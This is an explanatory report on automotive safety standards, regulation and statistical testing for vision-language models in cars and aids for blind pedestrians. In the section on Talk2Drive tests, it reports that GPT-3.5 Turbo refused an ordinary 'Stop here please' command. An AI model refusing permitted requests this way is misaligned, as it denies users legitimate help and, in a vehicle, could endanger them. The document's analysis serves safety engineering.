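| ISO/PAS 8800 | What extra care does AI need? | AI in safety-related vehicle systems |
| UL 4600 | Can the developer argue convincingly that the whole product is safe? | Products that operate without human supervision |
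| ISO/TS 5083 | How should a developer design, test and look after an automated driving system? | Driving automation at levels 3 and 4 |

At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the system watches the road and a person must take over on request. At level 4, nobody needs to take over within the system's operational design domain.

### ISO 26262: what if a part breaks?

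ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed memory chip or a software bug. Engineers list the dangerous events that a fault could cause and rate each one on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out the scales and the table that combines them:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain).
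- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). It describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs.
- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). As long as no rating is zero, the table is equivalent to a simple sum:

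total = S + E + C

A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gets no safety grade and is labeled QM, for ordinary quality management.

Suppose a fault stops a driverless car from reporting a pedestrian in city traffic. At 50 kilometres per hour the pedestrian may die (S3), cars in cities meet pedestrians on almost every journey (E4), and nobody is at the wheel to brake (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so preventing this event requires level D. The table shows how the level changes with the situation. The ratings are illustrative.

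| Fault: the car fails to report a pedestrian | S | E | C | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car in a city | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Level 2 car in a city, driver can normally brake in time | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Warning function only, driver already watching the road | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| Driverless car on a motorway, pedestrians very rare | 3 | 1 | 3 | A |

Engineers can reasonably disagree about these ratings, especially controllability. A driver who has come to rely on the warnings may brake later than assumed in the third row.

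The grade applies to the parts that must prevent the event, but engineers can split it between independent parts. They could assign all of level D to a specialised detector and the brakes, and none to a language model. The language model could then add warnings, provided that its mistakes cannot make the rest of the system less safe. This is the easiest way to fit such a model into a car, but it means the safety argument cannot rely on the model.

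Level D controls how strictly engineers specify, review and test a system. It also sets a target for random hardware faults of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, but it sets no such target for recognition errors by a working model, such as mistaking a child for a shadow.

### ISO 21448: what if nothing breaks?

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers systems that work as designed but are still dangerous. The danger can come from a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can do, and ISO calls either a functional insufficiency. NHTSA used the same term in its letter about driverless cars and emergency crews.

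A functional insufficiency does harm only when something in the scene, which ISO calls a triggering condition, exposes it. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. For the stopped bus, the triggering condition could be low sun that hides the feet beneath the bus, and the functional insufficiency would be the model's poor vision in glare.

Most of the language-model failures in earlier sections come under ISO 21448, because the models that answered without using the image, or ignored the word "not", had no broken parts. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) similarly notes that ISO 26262 covers AI poorly, while ISO 21448 covers it explicitly. But a memory fault that corrupts the model's parameters comes under ISO 26262, and a sign put up to trick the model comes under a cybersecurity standard.

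ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The numbers follow *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022).

| Area | Do the developers know the scenario? | Does the system behave dangerously? | Example for a vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A pedestrian ten metres ahead in daylight, whom the model reports reliably |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Dirt on the lens that covers a road user |
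| 3 | No | Yes | An untested scene that the model misreads |
| 4 | No | No | An untested scene that the model happens to handle well |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. Testing moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2 by revealing the danger, and a repair or a restriction on use can then move it to area 1. Guo and Song's experiments revealed the danger of dirt on the lens, but their repair was only partial, so the scenario stays in area 2.

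*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the areas represent numbers of scenarios, not amounts of risk, so one unknown scenario that occurs every day can matter more than a hundred that almost never occur. Developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios directly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring how many hazardous scenarios exist. This gap is a particular problem for a language model, because rewording a question can create a new scenario.

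A function with a low grade under ISO 26262 may still be unsafe under ISO 21448. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, a level 2 function lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The AI mistakes a similar-looking road beside a motorway for the motorway itself and offers hands-free driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The researchers rated the event S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, which gives no safety grade. Under ISO 21448, the same event needs further assessment because both severity and controllability are above zero.

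They then wrote sample requirements for the AI that judges whether the road is suitable. It must be right at least 99 per cent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The second requirement is far stricter, because at five judgements per second the AI makes 180,000 in ten hours, and 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. Another requirement gives the car 100 milliseconds to start a takeover request once the AI's confidence falls below 0.80. A model that needs 704 milliseconds per decision could not meet this on its own.

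### Three documents about AI and automated driving

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the two older standards to AI. It explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements. Developers must instead build a safety argument for each project.

Data is a large part of that argument. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers must link every AI safety requirement to data requirements, and link the data back to the safety requirement. For example, if a model must detect children partly hidden by parked vehicles, its developers should be able to identify the images used to train and test it for this. After release, developers collect data from the road and look for new risks. If they retrain the model, they must validate and approve it again before releasing the new version.

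ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI installed in production vehicles and its interaction with AI outside the vehicle, but ISO leaves the development of the outside AI to other guidance. A carmaker that sends camera images to a commercial model on a remote server would therefore have to account for the model's effect on the car, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover how the supplier built the model.

UL 4600 is about the safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. A developer might claim that a car is acceptably safe near stopped buses and divide this into smaller claims: the car detects a person who steps out, it slows down when it cannot see behind the bus, and it still does both after a software update. Each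 claim needs its own evidence, which makes a missing test easier to spot.

According to UL, UL 4600 contains no performance criteria and no acceptable level of risk. Two developers could therefore follow it and accept different rates of missed pedestrians. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says that it gives criteria for judging a safety case but does not prescribe what the case looks like. The standard covers only products that operate without human supervision, so a function that warns a driver is outside its scope.

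ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the design, testing and operation of level 3 and level 4 systems, including risk acceptance criteria, monitoring on the road, management of changes and instructions for emergency crews. It exempts systems that were already in use or development when it was published in April 2025, which would include the driverless taxis running at that time. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that level 3 and level 4 systems need both UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not sufficient for them.

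### A vision-language model against five requirements

Though their wording differs, these documents require a stated specification, traceable training data, repeatable output, known limits and control of updates. How far a vision-language model can meet these requirements depends on whether the carmaker stores a fixed copy in the car or uses a commercial model on a remote server.

| Requirement | Open model stored in the car | Commercial model on a remote server |
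|---|---|---|
| Stated specification | For a narrow task | For a narrow task |
| Traceable training data | For added driving data, rarely for the original web data | No |
| Repeatable output | Yes, with fixed settings | Difficult to guarantee |
| Known limits | In part | In part |
| Control of updates | Yes | Only as far as the supplier allows |

"Report anything dangerous" is too vague a specification to test. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) instead used a fixed list: cars, buses, trucks, bicycles, motorcycles, pedestrians, and traffic lights with their colour. Eight rules defined what the models should count. For example, objects had to be on the road, so people on the pavement were excluded. The study ran three models on 1,000 daytime photographs from Boston and compared their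 answers with lists made by people.

| Result | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a perfect list | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Objects overlooked | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |
| Objects invented | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |

Requiring a perfect list is a strict test, because a model that counts seven cars out of eight fails. The overlooked objects are more worrying, since even GPT-4.5 missed about 1.6 per photograph, in daylight and without bad weather. Although the models tested are older, the method would work for any model. But as in Zhou and colleagues' work, the categories were fixed, so a model could not report a mattress or a kangaroo.

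Traceable training data is harder to provide. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, points out that carmakers used to control a model from data collection to testing. With a general-purpose model, they have little access to the training data and little say in how the developer chose it. A carmaker can document the driving scenes it adds later, as NVIDIA did with its labelled clips, but this doesn't explain what the model learned before. The paper also cites research in which further training on apparently harmless data had unintended effects on a model's behaviour.

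An engineer can make a model's output repeatable by having it always pick the most probable word. With fixed software and hardware, the same image and question should then produce the same answer. However, that answer can still be wrong, and a slightly different image or question can change it.

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tried to catch errors while the model runs. They asked LLaVA about each photograph five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the first answer agreed with the other four. The check rejected 938 of the 1,000 answers, so a car that used only approved answers would have had none for 94 per cent of the photographs. They counted 57 of the 62 approved answers as correct, and 690 of all 1,000. The main test found only 78 perfect lists, so the two tests must define a correct answer differently. The check's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect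 answers, was 53 per cent, and guessing would score 50. Each response took about six seconds.

A model's response time must also have a dependable upper limit. Feakins and colleagues tested four commercial models in Talk2Drive, open software that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle actions. GPT-3.5 Turbo was fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to action with a maximum of 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds. The test used 30 spoken commands and no camera, so it does not measure hazard detection, but a safety argument must cover the slowest response. Alpamayo-R1 wrote its reasons in under a tenth of a second in NVIDIA's test, so Feakins and colleagues go too far in concluding that models that reason before answering are unsuitable for cars.

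In the same test, when the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. Such a refusal may be a sensible safeguard in a chatbot, but it can cause a crash in a car. According to Feakins and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 discusses aligning an AI system with human values and intentions in only a few short sections. They could not complete their own safety argument for a language model that controls steering because they had too little evidence on delay and unwanted behaviour.

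The requirement that a detector's limits be known is the hardest to meet fully. Researchers can list conditions in which a model does badly, such as distant pedestrians or covered lenses, and a carmaker can restrict its use accordingly, but the list keeps growing. A specialised system has fewer limits to find because its task is narrower. For example, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system, which only has to detect pedestrians and brake.

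In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose reusable templates for arguing that a vision-language-action model is safe. They considered what would happen if a passenger gave a dangerous instruction in nine situations, such as overtaking and reversing. One template argues that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. They applied both to SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator. The templates help engineers avoid overlooking a situation, but they concern instructions more than missed hazards. The SimLingo safety case relies partly on the model processing camera information "properly", and a working safety case would need to replace that word with distances and error rates.

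A carmaker can easily control updates to a model if it stores and freezes its own copy. If a commercial supplier hosts the model, the supplier can change or withdraw it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 preview from its API in July 2025, more than a year before Mahawatta Dona and colleagues published their test of it. A carmaker that had qualified this model would have had to qualify a replacement.

### What the law requires of cars in December 2026

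The EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries apply UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. Four of these regulations are relevant here:

- Regulation 152 sets track tests for automatic emergency braking in cars. EU law has required braking for pedestrians and cyclists on all newly registered cars since July 2026.
- Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists.
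- Regulation 171 covers level 2 assistance. The driver remains responsible, and the system must check that the driver is paying attention.
- Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved process for software updates. An update that affects an approved feature may need a new approval.

These regulations govern what the vehicle does, so a manufacturer may use a vision-language model if the vehicle meets them. A wider UN regulation on automated driving is not yet in force in early December 2026. In January, a UN working party approved a draft based on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring after release. It sent the draft to its parent body for a vote in June, and UN regulations take at least six months to come into force after adoption.

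In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government does not approve vehicles before sale. NHTSA can investigate and order recalls. Manufacturers must also report certain crashes that involve automated driving or level 2 assistance. No federal standard measures how well a driverless car recognises hazards in general.

The closest standard is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which covers automatic emergency braking. The version NHTSA issued in 2024 applies to nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029, though carmakers have challenged it in court. The tests include pedestrians in darkness and a child-sized dummy that comes out from behind parked cars. Two other tests check for false alarms by driving the car over a steel plate and between two parked cars. Passing shows that a car can handle these situations,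 but two harmless scenes are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate.

The EU's AI Act puts motor vehicles in a group of products to which its requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues write that a vision-language model used as a safety component in a car would have to comply with the requirements, but any such duty would come from the vehicle rules rather than directly from the Act.

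The 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change this arrangement for cars. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For now, a carmaker's obligations in Europe come mainly from vehicle law.

### Is a walking aid a medical device?

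None of the five documents covers a phone assistant for blind pedestrians. The ISO documents cover road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers machines that move by themselves, which might include a robot guide dog.

Whether such an assistant is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do, as shown by its labels, instructions and advertising. EU law counts software intended to compensate for a disability as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a category called "electronic vision aid" for devices with a medical purpose that turn images into sound or touch.

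| Status | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device | Probably class I, the lowest-risk class; the maker assesses and declares its own compliance | Class I if it fits the electronic vision aid category; normally no FDA review before sale |
| Ordinary product | General product safety and consumer law | General consumer protection law |

Gemini Live and ChatGPT are general assistants whose makers warn against using them for navigation, so they are most likely ordinary products rather than medical devices. BriteAI promises safe walking with its glasses, which makes it easier to argue that they have a medical purpose, but a regulator or court would have to decide. Even if the glasses were a class I medical device in the EU, they would not normally be high-risk under the AI Act, because a device is classed as high-risk only if an outside body must assess it. Their maker would still have to evaluate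 and document them, and monitor them after sale.

The law sets no minimum recall for kerbs, stairs or approaching cars, whether the detector is in a car or a walking aid. Smart glasses must meet rules on radio signals and electrical safety, but these rules do not cover the accuracy of the glasses' descriptions. By contrast, a bicycle helmet must pass an impact test in both the EU and the US.

Injured users may have a better claim in the EU from 9 December 2026. A new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after that date, explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and a warning does not by itself make a defective product safe. This could matter for an assistant that describes rooms to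 blind people but warns them not to rely on it when they walk. The injured person must still prove the defect and that it caused the injury, which is difficult without a record of what the assistant said.

Developers of walking aids could voluntarily adopt the carmakers' methods. Under the ISO 26262 scales, wrongly telling a blind person at a busy road that no car is coming could rate S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D, the same as the missed pedestrian in city traffic. A missed kerb might rate S2, E4 and C1 for someone who uses a cane, which gives level A. For someone without a cane, the same mistake could rate C3, which would raise the level to C.

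## How much testing would show that such a model is safe enough?

Standards call for evidence from carmakers but set no minimum recall, so a developer has to choose a tolerable miss rate and work out how many test cases would show that the model meets it. That number is usually far larger than in any test described so far.

### A perfect score on 500 images

Suppose a model misses a share p of hazards. The chance that it catches all of n independent hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that misses 1 per cent would still get a perfect score on 100 hazards 37 per cent of the time, so such a score is weak evidence. The usual approach is to find the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

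(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If a model misses none of n independent hazards, its miss rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Hazards tested, none missed | Miss rate demonstrated |
|---|---|
| 100 | below 3% |
| 500 | below 0.6% |
| 1,709 (the size of DashBench) | below 0.18% |
| 30,000 | below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

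A single miss makes the test much longer. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one miss and 6.3 with two, so a developer whose model misses one hazard needs a test with about 47,000 hazards to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. The rule also works for false alarms. The earlier example of one hazard in 1,000 frames required a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent, and showing that takes 3,000 harmless scenes without an alarm.

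A test result applies only to hazards like those in the test, so a perfect score on 30,000 pedestrians in daylight does not show whether the model would recognize a mattress at night.

### Frames from one clip

Video seems to offer a cheap way to reach 30,000. A hundred hazards filmed for ten seconds each at 30 frames per second make 30,000 frames. But the frames in a clip show the same pedestrian in the same coat and the same light, so a model that misses the pedestrian in one frame will probably miss them in the next. A standard correction is:

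effective number = number of frames / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of frames per clip, and r is the correlation between the model's errors on two frames of the same clip, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With r = 0.5, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 200 independent ones, enough to show a miss rate below 1.5 per cent. With r = 1, they are equivalent to 100, one for each hazard.

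The cautious choice is to count each hazard once. Even then, clips from one city in one week share weather, street design and often a camera, so 100 clips may provide less evidence than 100 independent trials.

### Driving to safety

The same arithmetic explains why a carmaker cannot simply test-drive a car until it has been proved safe. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show how their death rate compares with that of American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The last column assumes 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

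| What the test should demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than human drivers', if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first figure comes from the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. The last figure also allows for bad luck, giving a car that really is 20 per cent safer an 80 per cent chance of passing. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would demonstrate an injury rate no higher than human drivers'.

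*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites similar estimates from two companies, 30 billion miles from Mobileye and 5 billion from Volvo, and criticises all these estimates for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. That criticism matters for a fleet with two or three deaths, but it has little effect on RAND's larger figures, which assume nearly 100 deaths, or on the 275 million miles, which was calculated without the approximation.

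Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost RAND's lowest figure, but it drove them in a service already open to the public. It reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. An independent study found a smaller difference for crashes of all kinds, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

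This is strong evidence that Waymo's complete system is safer than human drivers where it operates. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance, so the result does not carry over to a new car on unmapped roads. The result also does not show how much Waymo's language model contributes to that safety.

Testing the camera software directly would be even harder. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimated how many labelled images would be needed to show that perception errors cause few enough deaths on German roads. It assumed that each ten metres of driving gives one useful frame, that the car must be ten times safer than human drivers, and that perception errors may account for half of the remaining risk. In the most favourable case, the test would need 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost about 1.2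 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

### Choosing the dangerous scenes

Most miles contain no hazard, so developers turned to scenario testing, which creates dangerous situations in a simulator, on a test track or on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe how testers move from a general situation to a particular test. "A pedestrian steps out from behind a stopped bus" becomes a set of ranges for speed, distance and light, and then one test at 40 kilometres per hour, 12 metres away, at dusk. Testing every combination of ten values for each of six such quantities would take a million tests, and testers have no agreed rule for when to stop.

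A pass rate on chosen scenarios is not a risk on the road. To get from one to the other, testers must weight each scenario by how often it occurs:

overall miss rate = sum of (share of hazards in scenario × miss rate in scenario)

Suppose stopped buses account for 1 per cent of hazards and a model misses 5 per cent of them, while pedestrians at night account for 10 per cent and it misses 1 per cent. The model's miss rate is five times higher for buses, but it misses twice as many pedestrians at night as buses. Zhao and colleagues cite an old IBM finding that more than 60 per cent of software faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing many such faults makes a product hardly any safer.

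Scenario testing finds faults in rare situations faster than ordinary driving does, provided that somebody has thought of those situations, but it can be slower at finding faults in common ones. If a tester spreads 1,000 tests evenly over 100 types of scenario, each type gets ten. A thousand randomly chosen driving situations would include about 100 of a type that makes up a tenth of driving, but probably none of a type that makes up one in 10,000.

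*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using both approaches. The first part of the assessment resembles a driving-licence test, with set situations at several levels of risk. The second part tests the vehicle in simulated traffic where dangerous events happen far more often than in reality, then adjusts the results for the difference. For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out once in every 10,000 times a vehicle passes a bus in reality, but once in every ten times in the simulation. Each simulated crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash, so 20 crashes in 1,000 simulated passes give an estimated real rate of 1 crash in 50,000 passes. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the assumed frequency of 1 in 10,000.

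Their method treats the car as a closed box, so it would work with a commercial language model whose internals the tester cannot inspect. They also cite a finding that over 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test made up only of unusual hazards, such as kangaroos and mattresses, would therefore not cover the situations in which most of these crashes happened.

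### What a simulator must get right

For a camera-based language model, the simulated picture matters as much as the simulated traffic. The simulator has to reproduce small details, such as a pedestrian's feet visible beneath a bus, at the resolution the model's image encoder receives. It also has to reproduce glare, motion blur, compression and dirt on the lens. Other road users must react to the car, and the car must keep moving while the model writes its answer. If the simulator paused until the answer arrived, the test would miss the effect of a 0.7-second delay.

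Developers need to check for each task whether results from simulation carry over to the real world. One version of Luo and colleagues' planner did much better in simulation than in the real van. But the probes trained on simulated pedestrians also worked on most real photographs, so simulated images can be good enough for an easy question.

Zhao and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between simulator and road by running comparable scenarios in both. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). They require 95 per cent confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, and these results give only 83 per cent. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this only to 91 per cent, because more runs reduce random error but cannot correct a simulator that is too easy. The simulator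 passes only after the developers improve it.

Comparing simulated results with real ones works for near-misses but not for very rare failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, then 500 real scenarios will probably contain no failures, and a simulator that never produces one will seem to match. Developers then have to rely on other evidence, such as how well the simulator models light and lenses.

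### Two detectors and one camera

Engineers often reduce the amount of testing needed through redundancy, meaning a second system that does the same job. If two detectors each miss 1 hazard in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 10,000. Supporting the 1-in-100 rate takes about 370 hazards without a miss for each detector, while testing the pair directly would take about 30,000.

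The saving disappears quickly if the detectors tend to miss the same hazards. Gottschalk and colleagues measure this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when both always fail together. If each detector has a miss rate of p:

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation of errors | Both miss, when each misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |
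| 0.1 (about a tenth of misses shared) | 1 in 900 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 170 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs, and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between the two networks' errors. Giving the networks different training images lowered the correlation, while changing their design or starting values had little effect. Training them to fail on different images also lowered it, but made each network less accurate. Networks that viewed a 3D digit from different directions shared fewer errors, but still too many for their errors to be considered independent.

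These were simple networks that got 9 to 34 per cent of images wrong, so the figures may not apply to road detectors. Nobody seems to have published how often a vision-language model and a camera detector miss the same road hazards. In Zhou and colleagues' bad-weather results, the best language models had much higher recall than an older detector. This suggests that the two kinds of system fail on partly different images, but separate recall figures are not enough to work out how many hazards both missed.

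A language model may recognize a kangaroo that the detector misses, but it cannot help if mud covers the lens or a child is only 6 pixels tall, because both systems receive the same bad image. A developer therefore can't assume that a language model and a detector sharing a camera fail independently. Lidar and radar are better complements to a camera-based system. Waymo's lidar, for example, detected moving feet that the cameras could not see. Even with these sensors, showing that the correlation between failures is low enough takes about as many tests as showing directly that both systems rarely fail together.

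Redundancy also affects false alarms, and the effect depends on how many detectors must agree to raise an alarm. The table shows results for hypothetical detectors that each miss 1 per cent of hazards and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless scenes, with all errors independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Hazards missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 5% |
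| Either of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Shared errors make every combined rule less useful than these figures suggest.

### Designs that leave less to prove

**Adding caution only.** A designer can let the language model slow the car but never speed it up:

speed = the lower of the planner's speed and the model's recommended speed

If the model overlooks a pedestrian, the planner drives as it would without the model. With this design, the developer has to show that the rest of the system is safe on its own and that the model's false alarms do no harm. The design would also prevent false text from overriding the cameras, which happened in the Uber experiments.

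The drawback is false braking, which can itself cause a crash. Liu and colleagues include rear-end collisions that a car's hard stops may cause in that car's own safety record, and a car that stops for an imaginary hazard can block a fire engine. Limiting how hard the model can brake reduces this danger and keeps some of the benefit. Suppose the model may slow a car by at most 2 metres per second squared, and does so for 0.9 seconds before a pedestrian appears. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour slows to about 43, which shortens the hard stop that follows from 13.8 metres to 10.4. If no pedestrian appears, the passengers feel a gentle slowing.

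The equivalent design for a blind pedestrian lets the system say "stop" but never "clear to cross". The user does not get an answer they may badly want, and the developer has to make sure the user does not take silence as permission to cross.

A second, independent program can check each planned path and reject any that breaks a simple rule, for example that the car must be able to stop within the distance its lidar shows to be free. At 50 kilometres per hour, with a response time of 0.1 seconds and hard braking, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. The rule fits in a few lines of code, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a model with billions of parameters. The check still depends on accurate lidar data and on a road dry enough for hard braking.

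A checker cannot reject a path for endangering a pedestrian that no sensor detects, so it does little to reduce the need for foresight. It can also reject safe paths. If it checks ten paths a second and wrongly rejects one in 1,000, it makes 36 false rejections an hour, and each one requires a safe alternative path. Language-model monitors that compare a stated reason with a path have false-alarm rates much higher than one in 1,000, and they share some of the driving model's weaknesses.

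A developer can specify that the model is only for use in daylight, on dry roads and on mapped streets, which makes it far easier to collect a test set that resembles its actual use. However, the model then doesn't help in darkness and rain, when drivers see least. The car must also recognise when it has left the permitted conditions, and it may get this wrong. A smear on the lens is harder to notice than snow, and the models in Awad and colleagues' test misjudged whether a clip showed winter weather in 1 to 3 per cent of cases.

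### A test plan for a hazard module

The plan below suits a module that can only warn a driver or gently slow a car. The pass marks are examples. The developer should set the actual marks before testing, and the test should use hazards that were not in the training data.

| Test | Procedure | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Ask every question again with a black image | The model declines to answer at least 99% of the time |
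| Altered image | Use pairs that differ only in the hazard, such as a bus with and without feet beneath it; also negate the question | Pairs count only if every answer is right |
| Repeated queries | Ask 20 times about each image | No hazard missed in any of the 20 |
| Recall | Test 300 independent hazards for each hazard type at each distance | No misses, which demonstrates a rate below 1% |
| False alarms | Run the module on 300 hours of ordinary driving | None, which demonstrates fewer than one per 100 hours |
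| Delay | Time every answer on the car's own computer | Any answer too late to act on counts as a miss |
| Updates | Repeat all of the above for each new version | The same marks |

Recall needs to be measured separately for each type of hazard and distance, because a model that misses all debris can still score 99 per cent overall if debris makes up 1 per cent of the hazards. Six types of hazard at four distances make 24 groups. With 300 hazards in each, the test would need 7,200, about four times as many as DashBench has clips. A module that had to work without a planner or checker behind it might need to miss no more than 1 in 10,000 hazards in every group, and showing that would take 720,000 hazards.

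Asking a model about the same image repeatedly, as in the chair-counting test, does not increase the number of independent hazards tested. Even if the model answers correctly 20 times out of 20, its miss rate on that image could still be as high as 14 per cent.

For a walking aid, the hazards would include kerbs, steps down, branches at head height and approaching vehicles, with distances measured in paces. The footage should come from blind users and include clips where the lens is covered or the view is tilted. Testers should count false alarms per hour of walking.

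Safety evidence for one version of a model may not apply after an update. Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual statistics assume a constant failure rate, but the rate may change when the software does, so a developer cannot just add the old version's miles to the new one's. Reusing the old test set is also risky, because the developers have seen its failures and may have corrected only those. Running both versions on the same fresh hazards reduces the testing needed to compare them. If the new version catches all of 3,000 hazards that the old one caught, it probably misses fewer than 0.1 per cent of all the hazards the old one would catch. A carmaker that uses a model on a supplier's server would need notice of every change, and access to the old version until the retest is finished.
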